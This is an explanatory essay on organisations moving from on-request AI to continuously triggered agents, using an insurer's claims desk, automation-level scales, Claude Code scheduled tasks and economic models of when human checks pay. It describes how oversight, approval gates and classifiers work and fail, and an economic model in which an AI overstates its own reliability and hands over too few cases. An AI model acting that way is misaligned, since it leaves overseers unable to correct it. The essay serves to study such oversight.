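# From AI that answers requests to AI that decides continuously in organisations

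## How an AI that runs continuously differs from one that is consulted

On-request AI works only when a person asks it something, and that person may use the answer or ignore it. Most people who have used AI at work know this kind. Continuously running AI starts on a schedule or when an event occurs, and handles case after case without a new request. AI companies now also sell agents, AI models that can use software tools to carry out a task in several steps, which customers can set to start every night or whenever a document arrives. Several things can change, not necessarily together, when an organisation moves from on-request to continuous AI. Which ones change affects how far organisations make the move, what encourages or hinders it, and what happens to the employees who used to make the requests.

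### One claims desk, five arrangements

Suppose that the clerks at a home insurer settle claims for water damage, and that the insurer brings in AI by stages.

At first, the clerks consult the AI. One of them has a hard claim because the plumber's report suggests that a pipe dripped for months, and the policy excludes slow leaks. She asks the AI whether the exclusion applies, then decides and enters the payment or refusal herself. She doesn't consult the AI on easy claims.

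Next the insurer connects the AI to the incoming claims. It reviews every claim without being asked and may add a note to the file, for example that the photographs are older than the policy. The clerk still makes the decisions, but a claim without a note now seems to her to have no problems. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without enough checking.

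At the third stage, prior approval, the AI proposes a decision on each claim ("pay £1,840"), and the insurer pays only once the clerk agrees. At the next stage, exception handling, the AI pays or refuses ordinary claims itself and passes the rest to the clerks, for example because the amount exceeds £5,000 or two documents contradict each other. At the last stage, later review, the AI decides every claim, and each month the staff check a sample of closed files. By then the decisions have already taken effect, so a mistake means getting money back or apologising to a customer who went without it.

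| Arrangement | Who starts work on a claim | Who decides | Who carries it out | When a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The clerk, by asking | The clerk | The clerk | While deciding |
| Unrequested comment | The claim's arrival | The clerk | The clerk | While deciding |
| Prior approval | The claim's arrival | The clerk, on the AI's proposal | The software | Before each decision takes effect |
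| Exception handling | The claim's arrival | The AI, except on claims it passes on | The software | Before the decision, on passed-on claims only |
| Later review | The claim's arrival | The AI | The software | Afterwards, on a sample |

An AI that comments without being asked differs from one that is consulted only in who starts the work. But a clerk who consults an AI also chooses which claims deserve a second opinion, based on her sense of what looks odd. When a claim's arrival starts the AI instead, the arrival is a trigger, which is a schedule, event or signal that starts a run in place of a person's request. Somebody has then already made the clerk's choice for every claim by writing a standing instruction, which applies to all later cases until someone changes it.

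Other combinations are possible. A person could start the work and leave the rest to the AI, as when a clerk asks it to settle and pay one claim without coming back to her. A program could also run every night to gather documents for the next day's claims without deciding anything. None of this requires a language model, since fixed rules can also decide cases automatically, as they did in business for decades.

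The person listed in the column for who decides may have formal authority, which is the right to decide, without having real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. Under prior approval the clerk has formal authority, but if she approves four hundred proposals a day without opening the files, she does not have real authority. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such decisions. It recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding and supervise it accordingly. Even an attentive clerk may hesitate to overrule the system because she fears the consequences if it turns out to have been right, or because she feels less expert than it appears to be.

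Exception handling works only if someone or something recognises the exception. A £5,000 limit is easy to apply, but an instruction to "pass on anything unclear" leaves the AI to judge its own competence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases among the common false assumptions about oversight. A system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody built a way for it to hand over the case. In the EDPS's example, a welfare system should alert a human when income records conflict with what the applicant declared, and transfer the case if necessary. If it doesn't, staff won't know that the case needed review.

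### A long run and a continuous one

Continuous AI starts work without a person requesting each task, though people sometimes use the term for AI that works for a long time. A check that starts whenever a claim arrives is continuous, even if it takes ninety seconds and the computer stands idle for most of the day. If a clerk asks an agent to reconstruct the history of a suspicious claim, and it spends six hours reading correspondence and comparing invoices, it is still on-request AI, because she chose the claim, knows the work is going on, and is waiting for the result.

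An AI runs continuously in the sense that its permission to start work continues. Some cases are hard to classify. An employee who tells an agent on Monday to do one job on Thursday has used a schedule, but only to delay a request. Pressing a button to start tonight's routine job early is also a request, although the agent is still following a standing instruction. The useful test is whether the system will take up further cases that no one has yet seen if everyone leaves it alone.

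### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers had a vocabulary for machines that do part of a job long before there were agents to apply it to. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation while studying machines that people operate remotely under water. Thomas Sheridan explained later, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that the original report never intended them as guidance for designers. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces the levels in a wording from 2000, which comes to this:

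1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to.
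10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

Prior approval at the claims desk is level 5. Later review is between levels 7 and 9, depending on what the AI reports and to whom. With exception handling, the level varies by claim, from 7 or higher for ordinary claims to 4 or below for those the AI passes to a person.

Consultation and unrequested comment can both sit at level 4. In both, the computer suggests something and the clerk does the rest, and the scale does not record whether she asked. Levels 8 and 9 do distinguish between a human asking and a computer volunteering, but only for the report afterwards. A revised eight-level scale in PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an encyclopaedia page from the petroleum industry, comes closer. At its level 2 the human asks the computer for options, and at level 3 the computer suggests them. The distinction disappears again at higher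 levels, where a computer that chooses an action and performs it on approval may have started because a clerk asked or because the post came. The omission probably did little harm in 1978, when the machine was an underwater manipulator with an operator at the controls.

The ten levels also describe a job as a whole. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into four functions, each of which can have its own level. At the claims desk, information acquisition means fetching the policy, the photographs and the plumber's report. Information analysis means working out whether the damage matches the claimant's account. Decision selection means choosing to pay or refuse, and action implementation means transferring the money. An AI that comments on every claim has largely taken over the first two functions but not the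 other two. The levels can also change over time. An insurer could let the AI settle small claims in the week after a storm, then return to prior approval when the backlog clears.

The four functions separate deciding from carrying out, which the single scale combines. But they start with acquiring information, so they leave out what prompts an AI to acquire it. One AI might fetch every document when a clerk opens a file, while another does so when a claim comes in. Both have the same level of information acquisition, but only the second will keep fetching documents if the clerk is ill.

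In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes a different criticism. He argues that a single scale suggests more automation always reduces human control, and he proposes measuring the two separately and aiming for high levels of both. An insurer that lets the AI decide every claim could still set tight payment limits and keep a switch that stops all payments at once. Another insurer could have less automation and also less control if its clerks approved whatever appeared on the screen. His proposal describes supervision better than the ten levels do, but like them it doesn't specify who starts the work.

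### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a shorter set of terms, in which a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These terms have an especially long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and one with a human out of the loop needs no human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) later cautioned that where supervision is very limited, a weapon may technically have a human on the loop but effectively have none. Formal and real authority can differ here, as they do at the claims desk.

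Terms such as "on the loop" are now used in so many settings that their meaning has become unreliable. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), an introductory guide, describes a model that sorts patients in an overcrowded emergency department. The model classes a patient as ineligible for emergency care, and a nurse weighs this against what she knows of the patient and overrides it. The guide calls this "on the loop". Whether that is right depends on whether the model's decision would have taken effect if she had not been there to review it, which the example doesn't say.

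In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a human as in the loop if the process can produce no effective decision without her, which they call a gate. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent or change them, which they call a switch. On the ten-level scale, the change from gate to switch comes between level 5, where the system waits for approval, and level 6, where it waits for a veto. If an insurer's whole staff goes home at noon, every claim goes unpaid at level 5 because nobody is there to approve it, whereas at level 6 all of them are paid. A compulsory sign-off is still a gate even if people perform it mechanically. The terms describe only a person's causal role, and Baum and Laux are clear that having the right role does not make her oversight effective.

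Baum and Laux also divide the on-the-loop position by when the supervisor acts. She may watch decisions as they happen and step in. She may review them later, when she can only change how the system treats future cases. Or she may set limits beforehand and revise them as she learns how the system behaves. The difference between real-time supervision and later review depends on whether she can intervene before a decision takes effect, not on how much time has passed. If the insurer holds all payments overnight so that she can stop some of them in the morning, she is supervising in real time with a delay. If the payments leave at once and she reads the file in the morning, she is doing later review. Because agents can make decisions too quickly and in too great a number for anyone to watch, Baum and Laux expect limits set beforehand to stay workable when the other forms fail. Their argument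 is conceptual, and whether people write good limits in practice is an empirical question.

Even the causal definitions don't settle who starts the work. When a clerk tells the AI to settle one claim and pay it, she is in the loop if the process begins with her request, because nothing would have happened without her, but outside it if the process begins when the AI receives the request. Baum and Laux accept that the answer can depend on where one draws the boundaries of a process. They give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless overruled, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver has a different role in each function. So "there is a human in the loop" is true of both a clerk who consults the AI twice a week and a clerk who approves its proposals all day, although their jobs are quite different.

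### How a triggered agent runs

A feature of Claude Code, an agent for programmers from the AI company Anthropic, shows the mechanism in detail. The launch post, *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, presented it on 14 April 2026 as "routines". The company now calls them scheduled tasks and still labels them a research preview. One suggested use is investigating software faults, and a single run goes roughly like this.

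A programmer first saves an instruction and chooses the AI model, the code repositories the agent may work on, and the connectors, which are links to outside services such as a messaging system or an issue tracker. Anthropic advises her to write a self-contained instruction that states explicitly what counts as success, because the agent will work unattended.

The trigger comes next. It can be a schedule, a message from another program, or an event on GitHub, where many teams keep their code. Here the company's monitoring software sends a message when errors pass a threshold, with the alert text attached. That text is labelled as untrusted data, and the agent should not follow instructions in it unless the saved instruction provides for that. This precaution matters because anyone who obtained the task's access token could send text to it.

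The trigger opens a new session on Anthropic's computers. The agent copies the repositories, reads the alert, retrieves the record of the error and compares it with recent changes to the code. Each event generally gets its own session, so two updates to the same proposed change start two sessions.

During the run, the agent can execute commands and can read and write through all the programmer's connectors, except any she has removed. By default, it can reach only a list of approved network addresses. When it finishes, the agent puts its proposed repair on a separate branch of the code and opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can examine before merging it into the product.

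Finally, the task's history lists each run as succeeded, failed or cancelled, but Anthropic cautions that these outcomes describe only how the session ended. A run can count as succeeded even if the network blocked every request and the agent got nothing done. A manager who checks only for failures will miss such runs unless they open the transcripts. They will also miss GitHub events above an hourly cap, which are dropped and never appear in the history as runs.

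The programmer can't choose a permission mode when she creates the task. Runs on Anthropic's cloud normally begin in "auto mode", in which a second AI model, a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person. Certain actions still stop the run until someone answers, including any that match a rule requiring the agent to ask. Repeated blocks by the classifier also stop it. The saved instruction doesn't count as consent to anything the agent does during a run, so any approval an action needs must come separately, ordinarily from the classifier.

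A requirement for human approval is more dependable when it is enforced outside the agent than when it is written into the agent's instructions. Rules on GitHub can stop anyone from changing the main code without a review, and they apply to the agent too, unless the programmer's own account has the right to bypass them. A message to a customer or a colleague has no such review stage, so people can read it as soon as the agent posts it. An insurer that used such an agent on its claims desk would have reason to build the approval into its payment system, so that the agent could not spend money without it.

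In one narrow case, the need for approval depends on what triggered the run. In Accept edits mode, a scheduled run may publish a new private web page without asking, but a run started by a GitHub event or another program must ask first. Anthropic gives no reason in its documentation, but the effect is to trust a schedule the user set more than a signal from outside.

The same product can be used at nearly all the stages of the claims desk at once. In uses that Anthropic suggests, one agent comments unasked on every proposed change, and another drafts repairs that take effect only if a colleague approves and merges them. A third labels new issues each weeknight, assigns them to people and posts a summary for the morning, when its decisions have already taken effect. The fact that a company has bought always-on agents therefore reveals little about how much it has let them decide.

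### Always-on products in 2026

The word "always" applies only loosely to Anthropic's products. A local task in its desktop application can access the user's files directly but, according to Anthropic, starts only while the application is open and the computer is awake. A command called /loop repeats work within an open session. Cloud tasks run even when the user's computer is off, but scheduled ones run at most once an hour. Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's platform can use scheduled deployments to start them at set times. Suggested uses beyond programming include preparing morning briefings from a calendar and an inbox, and sorting support requests.

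At launch, individual subscribers could have 5 or 15 runs a day, depending on their plan, and business users could have 25, with more available for an extra charge. Anthropic has since moved to hourly limits. Twenty-five runs will cover a team's routine nightly tasks, but an insurer with thousands of claims a day would need a system built for that volume. The suggested uses therefore tend to be drafts, summaries and checks that a person can review.

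### What is left for people to do

Workers can have five roles under these arrangements. The asker decides when to consult the AI and what to do with the answer. The approver accepts or rejects each proposal. The exception handler decides the cases the system refers to them, usually difficult ones with no easy ones among them. The auditor reviews decisions after they have taken effect, and can change how later cases are treated more easily than the case under review. The rule writer drafts the standing instruction, sets the limits and revises both.

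Only the asker starts the work, and this role is the first to disappear. Once the AI comments on every claim, nobody needs to ask it to, even if it isn't yet allowed to decide any claims. One person can hold several of the other roles. When a fault triggers an agent at night, the programmer who wrote its instruction is the writer of rules. She is also an approver when she merges the repair in the morning, a handler of exceptions if the agent had stopped to wait for her answer, and an auditor if she reads the transcript. Baum and Laux treat this overlap as a design problem, because someone who took part in a decision is poorly placed to check it independently.

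The doubling also affects responsibility. A scheduled task in Claude Code belongs to one person's account and is not shared with colleagues. Whatever it does through her connections appears under her name, so a message it sends at three in the morning reaches her colleagues as hers, even if she has not read it.

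## Economic models of when organisations stop checking each decision

An organisation that stops checking each AI decision before it takes effect saves the work of checking but lets through mistakes that a reader would have caught. Economists and operations researchers have modelled when this is worthwhile. Writers on AI safety had already debated the broader question of whether AI that only advises would remain in use once AI that acts became available.

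### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for advisory AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of highly intelligent machines. He distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool displays the result while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that practically all software can run as a tool, since programmers can separate the calculation from the action. He thought that even an extremely capable AI would be very useful as a tool, and far safer.

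He expected the objection that people would build agents anyway, to outrace their competitors. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. He also allowed that programmers could give a tool more freedom to collect data by removing particular steps of human review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. He conceded this only for data collection, but an insurer could move from prior approval to later review in the same way, without ever deciding to adopt an agent.

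Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that AI that acts will displace AI that only advises, because acting systems are faster, cheaper and better at learning, and because rivals will use them. These premises need to be tested separately, because not all of them apply to an ordinary employer.

The argument from speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. If a claim takes 50 minutes, 10 of them the clerk's, and AI cut the other 40 to nothing, the claim would still take 10 minutes, so the process can become at most five times faster. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay, so speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. As the machine's part takes less time, the person's part makes up more of what is left, and removing it becomes more tempting.

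The limit is on how quickly each case can be handled. An insurer that hires more clerks can handle more claims a day, but a clerk still needs ten minutes for each claim. How much this matters depends on the harm the delay causes. A trader can't wait for approval if a price is available for only milliseconds, but a family that must wait three days for a plasterer loses nothing if the money arrives ten minutes later. The delay is more serious if the claim arrives on Friday evening and the clerk returns on Monday.

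Gwern adds that the person may stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern says that by about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. A claims clerk has an advantage over those players because she may know things that are missing from the file, for example that a certain plumber writes the same report for everyone. An insurer would have to measure whether she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

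The argument from learning is about how developers build AI. An agent, which can act, can choose which data to collect and find out what its own moves lead to, while a tool that only predicts must make do with the examples it gets. An agent can also refrain from acting, so in principle it can do whatever a tool can. The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects that the two kinds of system specialise. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't insist on a human in every loop. But he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge fixed body of data, which takes 99.9% of the computing, and that a light addition then makes the predictor useful. His example was GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, so the proportion is weak evidence about the agents on sale in 2026. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) takes a related position. By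 Gwern's summary, Drexler expects narrow tools to win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

This dispute matters less to the insurer than it seems to. Even if Gwern is right about training, a company can use a model that learned by acting and still hold the model's payments for approval. The approval process also records which proposals the clerks changed, which provides corrections to learn from. An insurer that drops approval loses most of those corrections.

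Even if only some organisations prefer agents, the others must match them or lose business. Bohnsack and de Wet (2025), in *AI is the Strategy*, predict "synthetic competition" between firms whose AI systems react to each other at machine speed. Their evidence is one start-up, whose three founders aim for $30 million in annual revenue without hiring anyone, and an imagined version of the airline Ryanair. The pressure from rivals must also depend on how much a check costs relative to the value of the decision. A £4 check on a payment of £1,840 adds about 0.2%, which few policyholders would notice in their premiums. Spending £4 to check a decision worth 50p, such as which advertisement to show, would be absurd. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare or correlated disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but maintains that the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

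### When a check pays

None of this tells a manager whether to keep the approval step on a particular desk. For that she needs to know how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the clerks catch, and what an error costs if it gets through. Multiplied together, these give the average loss that one check prevents. Prior approval therefore pays when

**error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of a check**

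Suppose the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day, its clerks catch 60% of errors, each uncaught error costs £500, and a check takes £4 of a clerk's time. If the AI gets 2% of claims wrong, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × £500 = £6, so checking every claim leaves the insurer £2,000 a day better off. At an error rate of 1%, a check saves only £3, and checking every claim loses £1,000 a day. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 1.33%. An improvement from 1.4% to 1.3%, which hardly anyone would notice, therefore gives the insurer a reason to stop checking altogether.

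The quality expert W. Edwards Deming gave factories a similar rule for inspecting parts from suppliers. Under his assumptions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains that the choice depends on the fraction of parts that are defective, the cost of inspecting a part, and the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective part. For a claims desk, the formula must also include the share of errors that clerks catch, because they miss some.

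*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the cost of correcting an error. If the clerk spends another £20 of her time on each error she spots, and then settles the claim correctly only three times in four, spotting an error is worth £355 instead of £500. At a 2% error rate, the check then saves £4.26, barely more than it costs. The model also produces abrupt switches between doing the work, delegating it with checks and delegating it without checks, so a small change in the AI or the worker can end checking.

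The worker who decides how carefully to check may not want what her employer wants. Suppose an error costs the insurer £500, but the clerk, who risks only a reprimand, minds it as much as losing £200. At a 2% error rate, a check is worth £2.40 to her, which is less than the £4 of effort it takes, so she skips it. Huang and colleagues stress that this can happen without any bias or misjudgement on her part, and automation bias would be a further reason for her to check less.

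Managers can also put the wrong error rate into the rule. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends recording the AI's raw success rate separately from the quality of the corrected work, because corrections hide the AI's mistakes. If the AI gets 2% of claims wrong and clerks correct 60% of those, 0.8% of the finished claims are wrong. A manager who mistook 0.8% for the AI's error rate would conclude that the checks were no longer worthwhile. If he then cancelled them, 2% of finished claims would be wrong.

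The share of errors caught is not constant either. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when approval requests become too frequent or rushed. At a 2% error rate, checks in the example cost more than they save if the clerks catch fewer than 40% of errors. Only experiments can show what share people catch in practice.

The example so far assumes that every claim is equally risky. Suppose instead that 900 of the day's claims are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 100 are hard, with a rate of 5.5%. The average is still 1%, so checking everything still loses £1,000 a day. But checking only the hard claims costs £400 and saves £1,650, which is the economic case for exception handling. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a general formula, which adds the cost of automatic decisions, the extra cost of decisions sent to a person, and a penalty for errors in decisions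 that aren't sent to a person. If the system decides more cases itself, human work costs less but the penalty rises. The formula leaves out errors that people make. The £1,250 gain also disappears if the system can't tell which claims are hard.

### Checks in the middle of a job

When AI carries out several steps in a row, an organisation also has to choose which steps to check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can let AI pass its results from step to step while a person checks only the last. Lengthening the chain adds no checking, but giving one of its steps to a person breaks it and creates another point at which someone must do or review the work. A firm may therefore automate a step that a person would do better, to avoid breaking the chain.

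Reliability limits how many steps an AI can chain together. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten in a row without error only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 90% of the time. Better AI may therefore change little for years, until a longer chain becomes worthwhile and organisations drop several checks at once. Demirer and colleagues find some support in records of how people use Anthropic's AI, where it carries out neighbouring steps more often than scattered ones. They used a GPT model to order each occupation's steps, so the result depends on how accurate that ordering is.

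Checking only at the end is risky because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate where to put checks by weighing each interruption against the work that someone would otherwise have to redo. In a test with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, checks along the way cut the time to finish by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred them. Zhou and colleagues had in mind agents that completed perhaps 30% to 60% of long tasks. The agents of 2026 are much more reliable, which on the same reasoning justifies fewer checks.

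### One bad day in 57

Deming's all-or-none rule and the arithmetic for the claims desk both hold only while the process is stable. Twenty clerks seldom all make the same mistake on the same morning, but one AI that decides every claim can repeat a mistake across all of them, for instance if a redesigned form leads it to misread the date of the damage.

Suppose the error rate is normally 1%, but on rare days a fault makes 20% of claims wrong. On an ordinary day, checking everything loses £1,000. On a faulty day, each check saves 0.2 × 0.6 × £500 = £60, and checking all 1,000 claims gains £56,000 after paying for the clerks. One faulty day covers the losses of 56 ordinary ones, so checking everything pays again if more than about one day in 57 is faulty. An insurer may struggle to find out whether faults are that frequent, because even if one day in 57 is faulty, a 60-day trial has about a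 one-in-three chance of containing none.

However, nobody needs to read 1,000 files to discover that a fifth of them are wrong. A clerk who checks 50, at a cost of £200, will catch about six errors on a faulty day, against an average of 0.3 on an ordinary one. If she raises the alarm at three errors, she'll detect about 95% of faulty days and raise a false alarm on roughly one ordinary day in 290. Suppose that the insurer holds the day's payments until she has finished, and that after an alarm the clerks check the other 950 claims. Adding the cost of checks to the cost of uncaught errors gives these daily averages:

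| Policy | Ordinary day | Faulty day |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | £5,000 | £100,000 |
| Check every claim | £6,000 | £44,000 |
| Check 50, and the rest only after an alarm | about £5,050 | about £47,000 |

Checking a sample is the cheapest policy when the share of faulty days is between about one in 1,000 and about one in four.

Checking a sample also turns the clerk from an approver into an auditor. She now judges whether the system is working properly that day, rather than whether a particular family gets its ceiling repaired. Once the payments have gone out, the sample helps only if the fault would have continued the next day. She will also miss small faults. A fault that doubled the error rate from 1% to 2% would add, on average, less than a third of an error to what she catches.

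Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex systems, has long dealt with alarms of this kind. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that the more freedom an AI has, the more formal structure it needs, because rare failures can outweigh good average performance. An organisation should decide in advance which signals to watch, which readings count as trouble and how to respond. It might first respond to a breach by restricting what the system may do. If breaches continue, the system falls back on a cautious fixed rule, and if the danger persists, a person must authorise each action. For supply chains, Dai and colleagues suggest control charts, a factory technique that plots a measure over time and shows when it leaves its normal range.

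On this view, the specialist's job changes as AI becomes more autonomous. She first solves particular problems, then sets limits on what an AI proposes, and finally designs the full set of rules it follows. Dai and colleagues doubt that a second AI can replace such rules, since it often shares the first one's data and blind spots. Support for their design proposal comes mostly from simulations. In one simulation, AI agents ran a supply chain at lower total cost than human teams, but the gains depended on what information the agents shared and on hard limits such as budget caps.

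### Formal and real authority

The share of errors that clerks catch depends partly on how hard they look, which economic theory can also explain. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss who has the right to decide and a subordinate who recommends a project. Each can put effort into finding out what the possible projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever the subordinate suggests, because a blind choice might be worse. He then has real authority over the decision, although she keeps the formal right to make it.

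A manager who rubber-stamps a subordinate's proposals is responding sensibly to her situation. She investigates less when little is at stake for her, when his aims are close to hers, when he is likely to be well informed, and when she has too many decisions to make or must make them in a hurry. The economist Joshua Gans extends the point to machines in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a set of slides from the Technology Policy Institute: if a person's judgement gets worse as she oversees more settings, authority passes to the machine.

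When a boss interferes less, a human subordinate has more reason to investigate, because his findings are more likely to count. The boss gets this extra effort in return for the control she loses. An AI doesn't work harder when it is less likely to be overruled, so a company that stops checking the AI's decisions doesn't get that benefit.

Aghion and Tirole also analyse what they call contingent delegation, which is much like later review. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss can reverse his decision afterwards at some cost. She does so only if the mistake costs more than the reversal. If recovering a payment costs the insurer £150 in staff time and goodwill, its auditors will let errors of less than £150 stand even when they find them.

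Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to a company that must give the final say either to an employee or to an AI. The AI finds the company's best option with some fixed probability and otherwise finds nothing. The employee can also investigate, but this takes effort, and she prefers a slightly different option from the company's. Athey and colleagues describe the danger that people "fall asleep at the wheel". The employee's effort falls as the AI improves, because her own findings are less likely to matter, and it falls further if the AI has the final say.

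Their formulas allow a worked example. Suppose that the best option is worth 100 to the company and that the employee's favourite is worth 90 to it. The company's choice gives her half the benefit of her own. With the simple cost of effort that Athey and colleagues use for illustration, the company can expect the following:

| How often the AI finds the best option | Employee decides: how often she is informed | Value to the company | AI decides: how often she is informed | Value to the company |
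|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 100% | 90 | – | – |
| 60% | 70% | 81 | 40% | 74 |
| 95% | 53% | 92 | 5% | 95 |

The middling AI leaves the company worse off than no AI at all, even if the employee keeps the final say, because the company loses more from her reduced effort to find things out than it gains from the AI. The very good AI is worth having, and is most valuable when it has the final say. Between these two levels of quality, a company might do better with a less reliable AI than it could buy, because its staff would stay alert. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options that the employee dislikes, so that she works hard to pre-empt them. If the AI's quality hardly affects her effort, these approaches serve no purpose and the company benefits from a better AI.

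The basic model omits an important case, in which the AI is confidently wrong. The model's AI either finds the best option or gives no answer, so the employee serves as a backup rather than checking the AI's answers. Other models reach similar conclusions about effort in different ways. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites one in which managers put less work into forecasting demand once a machine also forecasts it.

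*Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models an AI that privately knows how reliable it is on a task and can offer to continue or stop. In the model, the AI values good work but ignores what the user could achieve by doing the task herself. Suppose her own work is worth 1 and flawless work by the AI is worth 1.5. She would want the AI to continue only if its expected errors reduced that value by less than 0.5, but it offers to continue whenever they reduce it by less than 1.5. An exception handler who relied on such a system would receive too few exceptions. Better tools for guiding and overseeing the AI reduce its errors, but they can also lead it to accept still more work that the user would rather do herself.

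In the same model, customers who delegate more benefit more from both autonomy and oversight tools, which could explain why companies sell the two together. Caro-Burnett scored 35 products and deployments with ChatGPT's help and found a correlation of 0.55 between the two features, rising to 0.90 among 14 general-purpose commercial products. He chose the products himself to show a range of designs, so the figures illustrate the pattern but do not establish how common it is.

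*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, proves that if an employer pays people based only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort from them grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. An insurance clerk who earns a bonus for every claim that turns out right gains from checking a claim only if the AI was wrong and she notices. To make £4 of effort worthwhile, the bonus would have to be £333 a claim at a 2% error rate and £6,667 at 0.1%, and the insurer would owe it on nearly every claim.

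The insurer could instead plant known errors among the claims and reward the clerks who find them, since it controls how many it plants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong. It adds that overruling the system should not harm the careers of employees whose managers measure their output.

### Losses that the calculation leaves out

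The £500 in the checking rule is what an error costs the insurer. The insurer loses money when the AI pays a claim it should have refused, but when the AI refuses a valid claim, the customer loses the money and the insurer keeps it, unless the customer complains. An insurer that counted only its own losses would treat wrongful refusals as savings and look only for overpayments.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on such gaps. The cost of automating work falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time, so AI can soon do more than people can afford to check. Each firm then has reason to deploy AI without checking its work, although the hidden damage may fall on others. They also expect a shortage of skilled checkers, because automation removes the junior work that teaches people to judge.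 These conclusions depend on checking remaining expensive. Where a sample of 50 files exposes a fault, people can check a lot of work in little time. They can check much less where the harm takes years to appear or nobody has agreed what counts as an error.

Liability can shift some of the loss back to the firm that caused it. If each wrong decision cost the insurer £2,000 in compensation, checking would save money at any error rate above 0.33%, a quarter of the earlier threshold. But a company could also keep an approver mainly to have someone to blame. The checking rule leaves out this benefit to the company, which might be large even if the approver prevented no errors.

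The rule doesn't account for legitimacy either. A customer whose claim the insurer has refused may want a person to hear her side and explain the decision, even if a clerk would be no more accurate than the AI. A hearing that confirms a correct refusal catches no error, so the rule gives it no value. But the law sometimes requires human involvement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation and human oversight under Article 14 of its AI Act. Where such a duty applies, the company can't skip it to save the cost of a clerk's time.

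*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that some tasks remain when step-by-step supervision ends, including giving people a way to challenge decisions, setting the limits of an agent's authority, and preserving evidence of what it did. It recommends concentrating human attention on actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the one who delegated the work. An insurer that followed this advice might have a clerk check every refusal before it went out but only a sample of payments, even if the AI made equally few mistakes in both.

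## Earlier systems that moved from giving advice to deciding

Organisations handed large numbers of decisions to software long before they could buy AI agents. In the 1970s, managers began to use decision support systems, which, like on-request AI, analysed and reported data but left the decision to a person. *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age*, a 2005 article by Thomas Davenport and Jeanne Harris in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains that these tools never caught on as other business software did because they generally needed skilled users and most had no connection to the programs that ran the business. Managers then had to carry out their decisions in a separate program.

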